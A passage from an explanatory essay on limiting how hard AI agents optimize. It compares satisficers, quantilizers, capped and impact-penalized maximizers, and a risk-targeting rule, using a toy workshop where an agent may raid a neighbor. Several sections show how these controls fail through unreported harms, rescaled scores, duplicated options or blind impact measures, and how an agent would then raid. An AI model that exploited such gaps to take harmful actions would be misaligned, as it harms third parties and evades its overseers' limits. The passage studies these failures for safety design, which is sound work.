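The weight rises after a harmful action and gradually falls after safe ones, and the step size η (eta) sets how quickly it changes. The penalty resembles attainable utility preservation, but uses ratings from several overseers instead of auxiliary goals. It adds up how far each overseer's rating of an action differs from that overseer's rating of a cautious baseline action.

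Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline does no harm and that the system observes every loss. It doesn't assume that future situations will resemble past ones. For the workshop, λ* is 60, the weight above which the agent does nothing.

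They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated it on matters such as harm and honesty. The baseline was whichever action had the fewest ethical violations. These are the averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one of the games:

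| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Reward | Highest λ reached |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always choose the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | n/a |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 0.49 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | n/a |

The actual rates came close to the targets, and violations fell by about 40 percent under the loosest target without a clear loss of reward. A person now has to choose α instead of guessing the weight λ in advance. This choice is easier to argue about because α refers directly to harm, as a quantilizer's harm budget does.

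However, α works almost like a quota in this system. Suppose the workshop uses this rule with the table's impact as the penalty, a starting weight of 0, a step size of 1 and a target of 5 percent, and counts each raid as a loss of 1. The agent raids the neighbor on its first five orders, which raises the weight to 4.75, and then switches to overtime. The weight falls gradually until raiding scores higher than overtime again. From then on, the agent raids once every 20 orders and works overtime on the other 19. It never chooses the normal run, because the weight never reaches 6.7. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which a target rate makes little sense.

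The rule also needs somebody to notice the harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice reports of losses may be sparse or come from a judge who makes mistakes. If the neighbor is abroad and nobody reports the raids, every order counts as safe and the weight falls by 0.05 with each order. An agent starting at a cautious weight of 10 would begin raiding after 110 orders and would raid on every order after that.

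## How the rules respond when the options change

A penalty weight, threshold or quantilizer's fraction that works for one list of plans can fail on another. So far the designer has adjusted the rule while the workshop's plans mostly stayed the same. If we keep the rules fixed and change the plans instead, we can see what each agent's restraint depends on.

| Rule | What it bounds | Free parameter | What could fix the parameter | Does it select moderate plans? |
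|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility satisficer | What a plan must achieve to be acceptable | Threshold | The customer's order, or the cost of searching | No, it only permits them |
| Capped maximizer | How much an outcome can be worth | Cap | The customer's order | No, it selects the most reliable plan |
| Quantilizer | How much likelier a plan can become than under the base distribution | Fraction q | A budget for harm, or the proxy's average error | Mostly, if high-scoring ordinary plans are mostly moderate |
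| Penalized maximizer | Side effects | Weight λ | The harm that a unit of impact tends to do | Yes, if immoderate plans have enough measured impact |

The first two rules can both take their number from the order for 100 clips, and neither excludes raiding the neighbor. The quantilizer also depends on its base distribution, and the penalized maximizer on its baseline and distance measure.

The next table shows the chance of a raid in the original workshop and after three changes. The satisficer is equally likely to choose any acceptable plan, and its designer squares the threshold when she squares the scores.

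| Rule | Original plans | New method added | Scores squared | Normal run split in six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Satisficer, threshold of 100 clips | 33% | 25% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Capped maximizer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2-quantilizer, operators' habits | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2-quantilizer, uniform base | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| Penalized maximizer, λ = 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

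### A better method that nobody has used

Suppose an engineer invents F, a new way to run the workshop's own machines. It makes 150 clips on average, has a 0.99 chance of filling the order and an impact of 2, and does no hidden harm. No operator has tried it, so its base probability is zero.

F makes more clips than overtime, more reliably and with less impact, but no quantilizer based on the operators' record will choose it. At q = 0.2, the agent's choices are the same as before.

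The guarantee depends on this refusal, because the agent cannot know that F is harmless. If the agent used F for one order in 1,000 and F did a million units of harm each time, the average harm would be 1,000 units per order, and the owners could not have predicted this from their past bills for damage. The quantilizer limits itself to actions with precedent, so it excludes good inventions as well as disastrous ones.

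The owners could create a precedent by having the operators use F. If F replaced an eighth of their slow runs, its base probability would be 0.05, and a 0.2-quantilizer would choose it a quarter of the time. That quarter would come entirely from the normal run's share, because the normal run is the plan at the cutoff, so the raid's probability would stay at 5 percent.

The satisficer accepts F along with the normal run, overtime and the raid. Its chance of a raid falls from a third to a quarter only because it has one more plan to pick from. F cuts the raid's advantage from 4.9 percentage points to 0.9 (0.999 against 0.99), but the capped maximizer still raids because it acts on any advantage.

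At λ = 10, F scores 150 − 20 = 130 and the normal run scores 80, so the penalized agent switches to F. It would switch at any λ between about 4.3 and 75. I think this is the best response of the four, but it relies entirely on the impact measure. If F gave off a poison that the measure missed, F would still score 130. The agent also now makes 150 clips for an order of 100. Before F was available, it stopped at 100 because the other ways of making more had too much impact.

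### Squared scores

If the designer squares the scores of the original five plans, the normal run goes from 100 to 10,000, overtime from 120 to 14,400 and the raid from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The plans stay in the same order.

The quantilizer uses only the order, so exaggerating the raid's advantage has no effect on its choices.

This holds only if the designer squares each plan's average. If she squares the number of clips in each possible outcome and then takes the average, the order of the plans can change. A plan with a 1 percent chance of making 2,000 clips and a 99 percent chance of making none averages 20 clips, which puts it below the slow run. But its average square is 40,000, which would put it above a reliable 120 clips, whose square is 14,400.

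If the designer squares both the score and the threshold, the satisficer accepts the same plans as before. If she squares the score but leaves the threshold at 100, the slow run passes with a score of 3,600, because the threshold is now equivalent to ten clips. The capped maximizer's score depends only on whether there are at least 100 clips, so it raids as before.

The penalized agent changes the most. At λ = 10, the normal run scores 9,980, overtime 14,350 and the raid 998,000, so the agent switches from the normal run to the raid. Raising λ doesn't fix this. A designer who multiplies every score by ten can also multiply λ by ten. Pitis (2026) makes a similar point about the Boltzmann rule in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Under this rule, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how strongly the agent favors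 better actions. There is no right β until someone sets the scale of the rewards.

But squaring stretches high scores more than low ones, and changing λ can't undo that. The normal run now scores 10,000 for 2 units of impact, and the raid scores 1,000,000 for 200, so both earn 5,000 per unit. The agent raids the neighbor if λ is below 5,000 and does nothing if it is above. At exactly 5,000, the normal run, the raid and doing nothing all tie. The original agent was moderate because the raid earned few clips for its impact, and squaring the score removed that disadvantage without changing the plans or the penalty.

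For an agent that aims for an exact average, squaring the target and the scores can make a raid less likely. If the target is 100 clips and the agent can either do nothing and get no clips or raid and get 1,000, it raids one time in ten. If the designer squares the target and the scores, it raids one time in 100, because 10,000 is a hundredth of 1,000,000. Dima and colleagues note that most of their method gives the same results when a designer changes the units or zero points of her measures, but this doesn't apply to squaring, which is a different kind of change.

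### Six versions of a normal run

If there is no record of ordinary behavior, a designer might give every plan on the list the same base probability, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does. With five plans, each gets 0.2, so a 0.2-quantilizer always raids the neighbor.

Suppose someone rewrites the list and replaces the normal run with six versions that differ only in which machine starts first. There are now ten plans, each with a base probability of 0.1. The raid takes up half of the top fifth and overtime the other half, so the agent chooses each with probability 0.5. In general, with n versions of the normal run, where n is at least 1, the chance of a raid is

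5/(n + 4)

If another plan is split into 46 versions, the chance of a raid falls to one in ten. If the raid is split into six versions instead, a raid remains certain. The agent's behavior therefore depends on how finely someone describes each plan.

Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. Painting half the buses blue shouldn't make her more likely to take a bus, but a rule that counts each listed option separately predicts that it will. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on helping robots predict human behavior, calls the same flaw the "duplicates problem." Pitis describes a language model with 11 equally good answers, 10 of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 percent.

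The usual fix is to group similar options, choose a group and then choose within it. In the workshop, treating the six normal runs as one plan makes the raid certain again, because the raid had been less likely only as a result of listing the normal run six times. The designer could instead sort the plans into doing nothing, using the workshop's machines and using someone else's machines. Each group would have a base probability of one third, and the agent would still always raid.

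Unlike a uniform base, the operators' record contains information about how rare raids are. If the operators make a normal run 30 percent of the time, its six versions have an average base probability of 0.05 each. The agent then raids 5 percent of the time, however finely we divide the list.

The satisficer has the same weakness when it gives every acceptable plan an equal chance. It now has eight acceptable plans instead of three, so its chance of a raid falls from a third to an eighth. The two maximizers' choices don't depend on the number of plans, so the capped one still raids and the penalized one makes one of the six normal runs.

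The auxiliary goals in an impact penalty can also include duplicates. When the goals were making staples and painting signs, a normal run had a penalty of 0.03. If the designer lists staples in ten colors as ten separate goals, the penalty falls to 21/820, or about 0.026, because painting signs now counts for less.

### Combining the rules

These rules depend on different information, so one may still work when another fails. Yudkowsky similarly argues on Arbital that mild optimization and low impact complement each other. An agent that drives its impact as low as possible is likely to find any subtle flaw in the impact measure, and one that stops once its impact is fairly low is less likely to. But mildness alone isn't enough, because an easy plan can have enormous side effects. He would also give the agent a small goal that it can clearly achieve.

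We can combine all three in the workshop. The agent's score is its chance of filling the order, minus 0.1 for each unit of impact.

| Plan | Score | Base probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal run | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Overtime | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.20 |
| Slow run | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Raid | −19 | 0.01 |

Squaring the number of clips no longer matters, because the score depends only on whether the order is filled. The discreet raid with an impact of 16 scores only −0.6, although it left no workable weight when the reward was the number of clips. If the agent quantilizes this score with q at 0.2, it always chooses the normal run.

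If the impact measure covers only the workshop's own premises and rates the raid's impact at 1, the raid scores 0.899 and ranks first. A maximizer would then raid on every order, while the quantilizer would raid on 5 percent and make a normal run on the rest. The quantilizer's limit on each plan's probability holds whatever score the designer uses to rank the plans.

This protection is weaker when both parts have the same blind spot. If the operators raided on a fifth of their orders, the faulty impact measure would make the quantilizer raid every time. Yudkowsky advises designers to try to make each part safe on its own and not to deliberately rely on the backups.

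Dima and colleagues combine the ideas differently, giving each adequate action a probability proportional to e^(−βg), where g is a weighted sum of measures of danger. If we apply this formula to the three plans that the satisficer accepts, with impact as g and β set to 0.1, the agent chooses the normal run 57 percent of the time, overtime 43 percent of the time, and the raid about once in 700 million orders. If the designer switches to a unit of impact ten times as large without adjusting β, the chance of a raid rises to 6.5 percent. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with danger in place of value, so it has the same problem with scale.

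One of their measures is how far a plan departs from what people usually do. This is infinite for a plan that people never use, so including the measure would exclude F again.

A simpler combination would accept any plan with at least 100 expected clips and an impact of at most 2. An agent following this rule chooses the normal run from the original list, and either the normal run or F from the longer one. It gains nothing by hiding the run from the wire supplier to lower the run's impact from 2 to 1.9. It would also refuse to hand the machines to a program that maximizes clips, if the impact measure includes what the program does afterward. Arbital treats such handovers as the central difficulty, because building a maximizer may take very little effort. It suggests that building another agent could count as mild if that agent is equally mild.

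Taylor proposed her own combination, "targeted-impact" quantilization. According to MIRI, the agent would need to have a low impact within some restricted domain, but not overall. In the workshop, it might have to leave the neighbor alone but be free to use up the wire. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, questions whether this differs from ordinary quantilizing, since both seem to lead to the same condition.

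All these limits can make an agent less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect the safety gained by limiting optimization to justify the lost usefulness, because the limit restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless. It allows that better versions might keep the safety and lose less usefulness. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also doubts that quantilizing is worth the computing it takes. Getting an answer from the top tenth takes about ten samples on average, and getting one from the top thousandth takes about 1,000. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from a model of human behavior, and needn't be safer than that model.

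In the workshop, a 0.2-quantilizer averages 154 clips without the penalty and 100 with the combined score. Of the 54 clips lost, 45 came from raids, so the owners shouldn't miss those. Losing F is worse for them, because the normal run leaves one order in ten unfilled and F would leave only one in 100.
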